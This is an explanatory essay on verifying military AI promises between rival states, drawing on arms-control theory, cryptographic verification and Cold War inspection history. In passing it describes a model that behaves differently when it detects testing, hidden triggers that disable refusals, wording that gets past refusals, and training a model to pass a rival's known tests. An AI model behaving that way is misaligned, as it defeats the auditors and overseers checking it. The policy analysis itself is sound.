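# Intrusive Inspection and Military Secrecy in Proposals to Audit State AI Systems

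## What an audit would need to see, and what a military would fear losing

In an audit of a military AI system, auditors from outside the state that runs it check whether the system complies with a promise the state has made to others, such as a limit on what a model may recommend or which weapons it may control. The auditors might come from a rival government or an international body. Rival powers do not yet audit each other's military AI, and proposals for such audits borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, where hostile governments have argued since the 1950s about how to check one another.

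A state can check a rival's compliance from a distance with its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms control treaties call national technical means. It can also check with the rival's cooperation, as in an on-site inspection, where foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. The state that checks is the inspecting state and the state being checked is the inspected state; under a mutual treaty, each state is both. The inspecting state learns more through cooperation, including things the inspected state didn't mean to reveal. For example, an inspector who comes to count missiles also sees where the guards stand. This problem is worse with AI because what the inspector wants to examine is usually what the inspected state wants to keep secret.

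### A promise between two rivals

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals, Norland and Estmark, both use AI models to plan strikes. An officer describes a military aim and the forces at hand, and the model proposes targets, weapons and timing. Both governments most fear a proposal to attack the other side's nuclear command, which is the leaders, headquarters and communication links through which a state would order nuclear retaliation. A government that expects to lose its command within the hour may fire first, so each promises that its model will refuse to propose such an attack.

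Although the countries are fictional, the software is plausible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command applications that defence contractors already offer. These applications assign tasks to drones and propose the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The promise is hard to check because it is negative. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, that a state can prove it has an AI capability simply by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. Norland can show its model refusing once, but it is harder to show that the model always refuses, or that there is no second model without the rule in another building.

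Estmark's auditors would probably ask first for the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how an AI model behaves. With these they could run the model on as many scenarios as they liked, out of Norland's sight, and search it for hidden triggers that switch the refusal off. They could not confirm the promise just by reading the weights. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms control checks have so far relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that the methods for reverse-engineering a neural network are not yet mature enough to give evidence that AI experts would all accept. Even the fullest possible access would therefore yield good evidence but not proof. To grant it, Norland would have to hand over the whole capability, since whoever copies the weights has the model. Estmark could put the model to work, retrain it to drop the refusals,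 or run it through a thousand imaginary crises to learn what advice it would probably give Norland's planners and which false inputs mislead it.

The training data would show whether Norland had trained the model on plans for attacking command sites or on examples of refusing to plan such attacks. This is limited evidence, because a model can pick up a skill from general material that never mentions the forbidden task. The data may also be what a military most wants to keep secret. Estmark would learn from satellite images, intercepted messages and agents' reports which of its sites Norland watches and which of its channels Norland reads. An exposed intelligence source may take decades to replace, whereas a model goes out of date in a year or so.

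Auditors would also need to see the system instructions, the standing text that an operator places ahead of every request. These might run to a few pages, and would show whether the prohibition exists in writing and how Norland defines "nuclear command". An operator can replace them in seconds, so they prove only what the rule was on the day of the audit. They would also reveal doctrine, a military's rules and plans for when and how it uses force. Those might include how many civilian deaths a plan may risk or what provocation justifies a strike on an airfield, and an enemy who knows such a threshold can operate just below it.

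Usage logs, which record what officers asked and what the model answered, are the only item on the list that bears on real conduct. They would show whether anyone in Norland had requested a strike on Estmark's command and how the model responded. They are probably also the most sensitive records a strike-planning system has, because they would reveal target priorities, the pace of planning and the operations in preparation.

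With test access, auditors submit scenarios and read the answers without touching the file. This shows only that some model refused those scenarios on that day. Norland might have substituted a more cautious model, or the real one might behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. A few dozen answers would reveal little that is secret, but several thousand would show what the model does well, where it fails and which wording gets past its refusals.

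Test access also leaks information from the auditors to the state being audited. A model can refuse to target only what it can recognise, so somebody has to tell it, or its testers, what counts as Estmark's nuclear command. A realistic test would use realistic sites, so Estmark's auditors would be giving Norland a rough description of what the treaty exists to protect.

Arms controllers use the term "collateral information" for whatever an inspector learns beyond the answer to the compliance question. Much narrower checks than an audit of a strike planner raise the same worry. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) finds that even an agreement that only requires states to declare large AI training runs could let a monitor learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national security work. The inspected state also has to allow for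 what a rival with better analytical tools might later extract from stored records.

### Why nobody can return a copied model

A missile inspector cannot leave with the missile, but an AI auditor could leave with a copy of the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. If Estmark's auditors took such a drive away for study and returned it a month later, Norland could not be sure that Estmark had kept no duplicate. The burden of proving a negative now falls on the inspecting state, and Harack and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that data has not been copied.

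A later penalty would not undo the loss either. Norland could withdraw from the treaty and train a replacement, but the replacement would probably draw on much of the same data and doctrine, so Estmark's copy would remain a fair guide to it for some time.

### The window between too little and too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the most developed account of this conflict. Weapons are expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if both held back. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can let its rival observe its arming, and they try to explain why states refuse to do so.

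In their model, one state can invest in arms each period, at a cost and with some chance of success. The other makes offers over the issues in dispute and can respond to arming with war or its own arms build-up. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which raises the chance that the other side detects arming but may also improve the other side's prospects in a conflict. A deal must therefore meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. The first is that detection is likely enough to deter secret arming. The second is that the inspecting state does not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

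Let p be the probability that the inspecting state detects a violation in time. Let p_min be the lowest p that deters cheating, and p_max the highest p at which the inspecting state still prefers the deal. Where national technical means alone are not enough, a deal is possible only if p_min ≤ p_max.

A simplified example, with illustrative numbers and one round instead of the paper's endless sequence, shows how the two limits on p, the chance that inspections catch cheating, work. Suppose Norland gains 30 points by cheating undetected and loses 20 if Estmark catches it. Cheating stops paying when 30 × (1 − p) ≤ 20 × p, so p_min is 0.6. Estmark values the deal at 75 points. Attacking Norland would be worth 40 points to Estmark without inspections and 40 + 50p with them, because it learns from inspections where Norland is weak. The deal remains the better choice while 40 + 50p ≤ 75, so p_max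 is 0.7. The deal therefore holds under any inspection scheme that catches cheating between 60 and 70 per cent of the time.

If Norland instead keeps its strike planner in the same building as its intelligence files, Estmark learns more from each visit, and an attack becomes worth 40 + 70p. The ceiling falls to 0.5 while the floor stays at 0.6, so no deal is possible, even though both governments would prefer one to none. Lowering the stakes can make a deal possible again. If undetected cheating were worth only 10 points, a detection rate of one in three would be enough. In the paper's nuclear example, limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when the state is already allowed a hundred.

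Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring were imperfect. This is the paper's most useful result for designing an AI audit. It suggests trying to reduce how much the audit reveals for a given chance of detecting cheating, perhaps before trying to raise that chance.

In the model, a state can also have reasons for secrecy other than hiding that it is arming. In the proofs in their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman have the arming state stay closed even when its rival already knows that it is arming, only to protect its position in a conflict. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect, which is the situation of Norland and Estmark. In that version, the deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

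The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits and what is kept nearby. Inspection must be more intrusive when the limited items are small, quick to make, produced at many sites and similar to civilian goods, and each visit puts more at risk when other secrets share the site. The paper contrasts warships, which are large and hard to mistake, with cyber weapons. A strike-planning model is difficult on nearly every count, because it is a file, runs on general-purpose hardware and is kept among other military secrets. Distant monitoring helps little, because satellites can indicate the rough size of a data centre but, as Harack and colleagues explain, not which computations happen inside. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. They are far more hopeful about data-centre computations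 in general, which they expect to go from unverifiable to verifiable over the same period. A strike planner would mostly run in a data centre, so the more hopeful assessment probably fits it technically, though the gloomier one probably fits it politically.

### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings, one of which is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted assurance that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, nearly always at places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam's life. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA, which had penetrated earlier inspection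 teams, reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. An inspection thorough enough to show that Iraq had disarmed could therefore also have helped Saddam's enemies kill him. Coe and Vaynman doubt, based on this episode, that a neutral inspectorate would solve the problem by itself, since a state may expect its enemy to infiltrate the inspectorate.

Iraq fits the theory well, except that the model assumes both sides know how much an inspection would harm the inspected state. According to the paper itself, American officials largely did not know this and took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Some of the failure came from that misreading, which the model leaves out.

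Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but never managed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so ordinary espionage could track them. Aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on air forces and armies would have needed inspectors. The Allies had made inspection work in defeated Germany, but Britain refused it. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far stocks of war material had run down, and ministers feared that France, once it knew, would stop believing in Britain's guarantee against German attack. Britain was hiding weakness, chiefly from an ally, and a military whose AI is worse than its reputation would have the same reason to keep auditors out.

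During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964 because it needed inspections that neither superpower wanted on its own soil. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspectors once satellites could count launchers. It limited silos and submarines, which were visible to satellites, rather than missiles. In the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, early proposals for inspection anywhere at any time failed, and a narrower scheme led to the INF Treaty of 1987.

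These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Another difficulty is that the distinction between a mild trade-off and a severe one relies on what policymakers believed at the time. Soviet leaders came to see inspections as tolerable partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, although the military facts had changed less than the leaders' political judgement about them.

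Gallagher's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), published some months before Coe and Vaynman's article, objected to treating arms control as a mainly technical exercise and neglecting political relations between the leading states. Coe and Vaynman argue, against explanations based on domestic politics, that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off is severe; otherwise leaders would accept whatever monitoring the hawks demanded. This argument holds if the hawks' demands do not change. It is less convincing if opponents of a treaty can always describe another way to cheat, and disputes like the one in 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year suggest that they often can.

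Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that both sides have to want a bargain before monitoring matters, and he thinks today's great powers don't feel the harm of going without one. Each also fears that looking eager will invite demands on other issues. The model leaves out this stage because it assumes that the inspecting state can always share enough of the savings from a deal to keep the other side in. Daley makes a related point about AI, that a state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. The objection seems weaker against the promise between Norland and Estmark, which rules out one especially dangerous kind of advice and doesn't change who is ahead.

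Vaynman has since added a political explanation. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, and argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics makes agreements more likely. If a state had been sure that its enemy would cheat, new doubt makes a deal worth risking, provided that the monitoring is intrusive. She still includes the danger of exposing weaknesses among the drawbacks.

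### Two tools from cryptography

Harack and colleagues write that some earlier work judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering methods that check a claim while keeping the underlying data private. In the arithmetic above, such methods would reduce what an attack gains from each unit of detection, and so raise p_max. Two of them recur in the proposals.

A cryptographic commitment is a short string, perhaps 64 characters, that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. It commits the owner to the file's current content without revealing anything about it. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The owner mixes in a secret random number so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the content. Norland could give Estmark such a string on the day the treaty takes effect.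 If Norland later brings a model to a test, the auditors recompute the string, and a match shows that the file is the same one. It does not show that the file is harmless or that Norland's headquarters runs it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The textbook example has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind auditor who suspects that they are identical. The auditor hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours is right every time. A bluffer has an even chance in each round, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million. The auditor can then be confident that the balls differ without learning which is red.

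With an AI model, mathematics replaces the balls, and the statement might be that the file with this fingerprint, given this scenario, produced this refusal. Estmark would learn that the claim is true without seeing the weights. Daley cautions that such a protocol can limit what its own record reveals, under stated assumptions, but a government must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. Estmark would also have to choose the scenarios, decide how many refusals are enough, and find another way to learn whether Norland keeps a second model.

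## What governments now promise about military AI, and what they keep closed

Nuclear powers have promised in summit statements, strategy papers and reports to treaty conferences that a human will stay involved when they use force, above all when they use nuclear weapons. So far none has offered its rivals a way to check this. The promise is simpler than the one the fictional Norland and Estmark made to each other, which no government has yet made.

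### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects this and similar statements from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and from India and Pakistan.

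The statements differ in how much they cover. In 2024, Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision, and the Trump administration made a similar pledge in May 2026. The word "informing" would matter if an AI system read radar and satellite data, reported an incoming attack and recommended a response that a president had ten minutes to accept or reject. This would satisfy the 2024 statement, because the president decides, but it might well break the 2022 promise if nobody examined the warning before it reached the president.

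Other governments' wording is looser. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility", and Russia told the treaty's 2026 review conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It is hard to think of an arrangement that would clearly violate either phrase.

The US Defense Department has had a stricter definition since 2012. A human is "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target, and only "on the loop" if the operator can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve anything. But the Arms Control Association finds that states have not agreed on a definition, and that the major nuclear powers are holding no active talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

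All these promises concern how an armed force works, and only indirectly the AI model it uses. An auditor with a full copy of the model's weights could run a million scenarios and still not know whether an officer reads each plan before approving it. To find out, the auditor would need the command procedures and the usage logs, including how long the officer spent on each plan. Even if the logs showed that the officer approved every plan within five seconds, this would arguably satisfy most of the pledges.

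### The September 2026 arrangements

Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026 produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them as a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Chinese statement gives few details.

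According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, US officials proposed the incident channel shortly before the visit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The channel would let each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency".

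The two governments published almost the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference may only be branding, but "superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability, so a strict reader could argue that a channel for superintelligence incidents doesn't cover a malfunction in an ordinary targeting program. A treaty with inspectors would have to define which systems it covers before anyone could inspect them.

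Lonergan points out that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanism and therefore aren't arms control. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. That seems right, and such measures can still be useful, but they would be weak in a crisis. If Norland told Estmark that a faulty model had launched its drones by mistake, Estmark would have to decide within minutes whether to believe it, with only Norland's past honesty to go on.

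Bessent gave a few more details in remarks the Treasury released on 11 November. Each side would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, and the two would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent gave no start date. Public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

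The exchange on testing is probably the part most relevant to audits. Two governments can compare testing methods without showing each other any model, and they would need to roughly agree on what makes a good test before either accepted the other's results. But a state that knows its rival's tests can train a model to pass them.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched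 without a human being involved".

These three promises differ. The first would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the last would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

The Chinese account of the meeting is narrower still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The language is not new, since Lonergan quotes a very similar line from the Chinese statement on the September summit. Bessent says the two leaders agreed to a limit on how they fight, but Xinhua reports only that Xi repeated a general principle.

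Neither account mentions any means of checking or quotes a joint text, which an auditor would need as a starting point. Bessent may still have fairly summarised a private conversation that Beijing preferred not to publicise. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

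Bessent also said in the interview that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", while arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead over Chinese ones. His claim about competition is plausible for the promise itself but less plausible for verification, because inspectors could learn which side was ahead.

### Military exemptions in European law

An auditor also needs legal authority to enter, and the main European laws on AI do not give it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" because, according to its preamble, public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Yet the international treaty on AI drawn up in the same year by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also provides that "matters relating to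 national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests either, but those activities must still respect international law.

The AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military purposes. A general-purpose model that a company sells to the public stays under the Act even if an army also buys it, so a regulator can ask how the company trained and tested it. The version that the army adapts for planning strikes is exempt. A regulator might therefore learn a fair amount about the civilian model underneath a strike planner but nothing about the targeting data or the instructions added later.

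Neither exemption forbids a government from inviting inspectors. In practice, though, the exemptions have left defence ministries with no experience of opening AI systems even to their own countries' civilian regulators, and they are unlikely to open them first to inspectors from a rival country.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company and supplier to the United States government, asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems.

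The courts have split over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

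The argument that persuaded the majority would apply more strongly to foreign auditors. If a domestic company's influence over a model is a security risk, a rival government's access to the weights is presumably a greater one. But the case is limited evidence about treaties, because Anthropic was asking for a one-sided limit, while a rival state can offer to accept the same limit itself. Two months after the ruling, by Bessent's account, the president agreed with Xi that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That overlaps with one of Anthropic's requests, so Washington may object less to the limit than to a supplier setting it.

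### Why states stay closed, and what openness could give them

The best argument for secrecy is that proving human control of nuclear weapons would show an enemy how to disable it. To prove that a person approves every launch, a state would have to show who that person is, where they work and how the order reaches the forces. An enemy with that information would know whom to kill or which link to cut to prevent retaliation, so even a government that keeps its promise of human control has good reason not to prove it.

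Inspectors might see other secrets, since Lonergan lists military uses of AI ranging from intelligence analysis to routine office work. She adds that China regards AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. If so, the Chinese government would probably also worry about what foreign auditors could learn about domestic control.

In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, which the Arms Control Association summarises, Russia called human control an important constraint on AI weapons. But it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. This is reasonable, since a state that accepts a vague standard lets its rivals decide when it has broken that standard. But traceability and explainability are roughly what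 an audit depends on, because they let an outsider reconstruct what a system did and why. An agreement drafted to meet Russia's objection would therefore give inspectors little basis for an audit, although Russia's comment, as the association summarises it, does not reject inspection outright.

The case for some openness rests on a danger governments already acknowledge. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine trust between states. A safeguard that other states cannot see does little to prevent this. If Estmark believes that Norland's machines can launch an attack without approval, it will keep its own forces ready to fire quickly, however careful Norland is. Norland then bears the burden of its safeguard without reassuring Estmark.

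Without revealing its models, a state could publish what it counts as human approval, as the United States has done in part, or demonstrate the approval procedure on a mock system with invented targets. An observer would learn what the rule is and that staff know how to follow it, though not whether they follow it in war. This would be weak evidence, but it would require little of the state and would give later inspectors a definite claim to test.

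On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, and a commitment to independent checks there would go beyond anything Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves. It would help with military AI only if governments explicitly included their armed forces, which European negotiators declined to do in 2024.

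## Why the Soviet Union kept inspectors out for four decades

Rival governments first argued about independent checks on a secret military technology in 1946. The technology was the atomic bomb, which only the United States had. For the next forty years the Soviet Union rejected nearly every proposal to bring foreign inspectors onto its territory, though it several times accepted inspection in principle and then disagreed about the terms. Mikhail Gorbachev reversed the policy in 1986 and 1987.

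### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) also called for the authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium, license and inspect harmless atomic work, and have free access to every country for its staff. Baruch expected ownership to make inspection easier because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant. Any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owner intended. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

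The Soviet Union began a crash programme to build its own bomb in August 1945. Under Baruch's plan, foreign surveyors would have looked for uranium across the country and foreign managers would have run its nuclear plants. The plan would have exposed the Soviet programme and then ended it, while the Americans would have kept their experience of building a bomb.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. According to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946), states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would consider how to police the ban. The United States would have disarmed before anyone had agreed how to check the Soviet Union.

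Gromyko rejected the American plan for several reasons. In July he argued that an independent control agency would violate national sovereignty and the UN Charter, according to press reports in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. A week later he said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, since no inspection could guarantee peace, according to *Atomic Energy Control* in the same archive. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show that by February 1947 his main complaint was that the plan would preserve an American monopoly. He wanted atomic weapons banned at once because a detailed control system would take a long time to work out.

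American officials disagreed about whether inspection was the basic issue in the dispute. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, said it was and thought Gromyko was trying to obscure it. A day later, Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, reported that State Department colleagues thought it probably wasn't.

Stalin's cables, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, mostly support Doyle's colleagues. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting international control. He suggested calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. Stalin may have conceded little, since the new bodies would belong to the Security Council system,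 where Moscow had a veto. Holloway cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, in which case better inspection terms would not have saved the Baruch Plan.

### Open Skies, 1955

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their military establishments and allow each other to inspect them from the air. He meant the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, to reassure both sides against surprise attack, but it would also have given each side maps and photographs of the other's bases. The Soviet Union had more to lose, because a foreigner could already learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers and public maps.

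Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955) recorded it as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*. Khrushchev said overflights would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had and leave all the weapons in place. Eisenhower remarked to Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet war hero, that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true of wartime.

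In October the United States offered to include its overseas bases, according to a chronology in a document collection hosted by ICAAD. Moscow did not accept that offer either, so unequal coverage was probably not its main objection.

Khrushchev's objection had some merit because Open Skies limited no weapons, so the photographs had nothing to verify. Krass (1985), in a study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes this disagreement as a lasting one between the two countries. Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without adequate checks, while the Soviet government considered checks on its forces without disarmament close to espionage. Krass thinks both sides were sincere.

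### What a seismograph could not settle

A ban on nuclear tests looked easier to check, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect one. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises the scientists' report, which proposed 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. The posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

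Underground tests were the difficult ones to identify because earthquakes also send waves through rock. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so in principle every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and some stations record a pull first. But if the event is small or far away, the normal trembling of the ground can hide that first movement, leaving seismologists able to locate the event but not identify it. A visiting team could look for signs of digging and drill for radioactive debris, which an earthquake does not leave.

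The Geneva scientists didn't settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious event justified a visit. The Soviet Union wanted the host country to provide most of the staff and wanted an effective veto over visits, which it later gave up. Foreign technicians living at permanent posts would have seen much besides their instruments, and a visiting team might have had to cross a region closed to foreigners.

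New American data then suggested that the scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake. Burr and Montford note that this was wrong, but it made the talks harder. Critics of a ban also worked out ways to cheat. One was cavity decoupling, which Daley describes, where a state explodes a bomb inside a large underground hole so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The effect was real, but how useful it would be to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave.

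By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which the parties would suspend for a time. They left their leaders to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the Paris summit scheduled for that month collapsed, as the U.S. State Department's *U2 Incident* recounts. The Soviet government could now cite a recent case of American espionage when it discussed inspectors.

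### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, because they thought visiting a fifth of the unidentified seismic events would be enough. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) explains that Soviet scientists had put the number of these events at no more than 60 a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American scientists expected more. The Americans would add one inspection for every five further events, up to a total of 20.

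Dean, the American negotiator, had met the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov in New York in the autumn of 1962. Kuznetsov offered two or three inspections. Dean replied that better instruments had reduced the number the United States needed, but only to about eight or ten. He also objected that three inspections would in practice be one, because a government would never want to use its last visit and have none left for the rest of the year.

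In late December 1962, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said that Khrushchev had accepted the principle of inspection and that only the number of inspections was in dispute, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962). Early the next year, Kuznetsov claimed in Geneva that Dean had accepted three inspections. Dean denied it, but the two men agreed that a "small" number had come up, and each government may have thought the other had conceded more than it had.

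By April 1963 the Western request was down to seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They suggested a quota covering several years, with more freedom about when to use it. The press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past) put the quota at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

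The two sides also meant different things by "inspection". Kuznetsov had spoken of "invitational" visits, and Dean could not tell whether a team would have the right to go or would need permission. In December 1962, Kennedy objected to Khrushchev's suggestion that inspectors visit only earthquake zones, since a tremor where earthquakes are rare would be especially suspicious. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections before the procedures, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the procedures first.

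Scientific evidence alone could not settle the choice between three and seven visits a year, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one of 60 unidentified events in a year is a secret test, and inspectors pick events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits would find it 5 per cent of the time and seven visits 12 per cent. If ten of the 60 are secret tests, three visits would catch at least one 43 per cent of the time and seven visits 74 per cent. Seven visits are therefore much better for detecting a series of tests, but either number would probably miss a single test. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, although a careful cheat would try to make its tests look ordinary.

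Whether a 74 per cent chance is enough depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how much a cheat would fear exposure. Gallagher makes a similar argument in *The Politics of Verification*, a history of test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder. Daley draws on her history to argue that technical evidence limits the plausible answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining doubt to accept.

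Dean's account mostly supports this. Seismologists estimated how many events would go unidentified, and the Americans asked for fewer inspections as the instruments improved. But seismology didn't require them to inspect one event in five. Moscow's offer of two or three inspections was a political concession and had even less to do with science. Kuznetsov maintained that national instruments could identify every test without any inspections, and he declined to produce evidence because it would only prolong the discussion.

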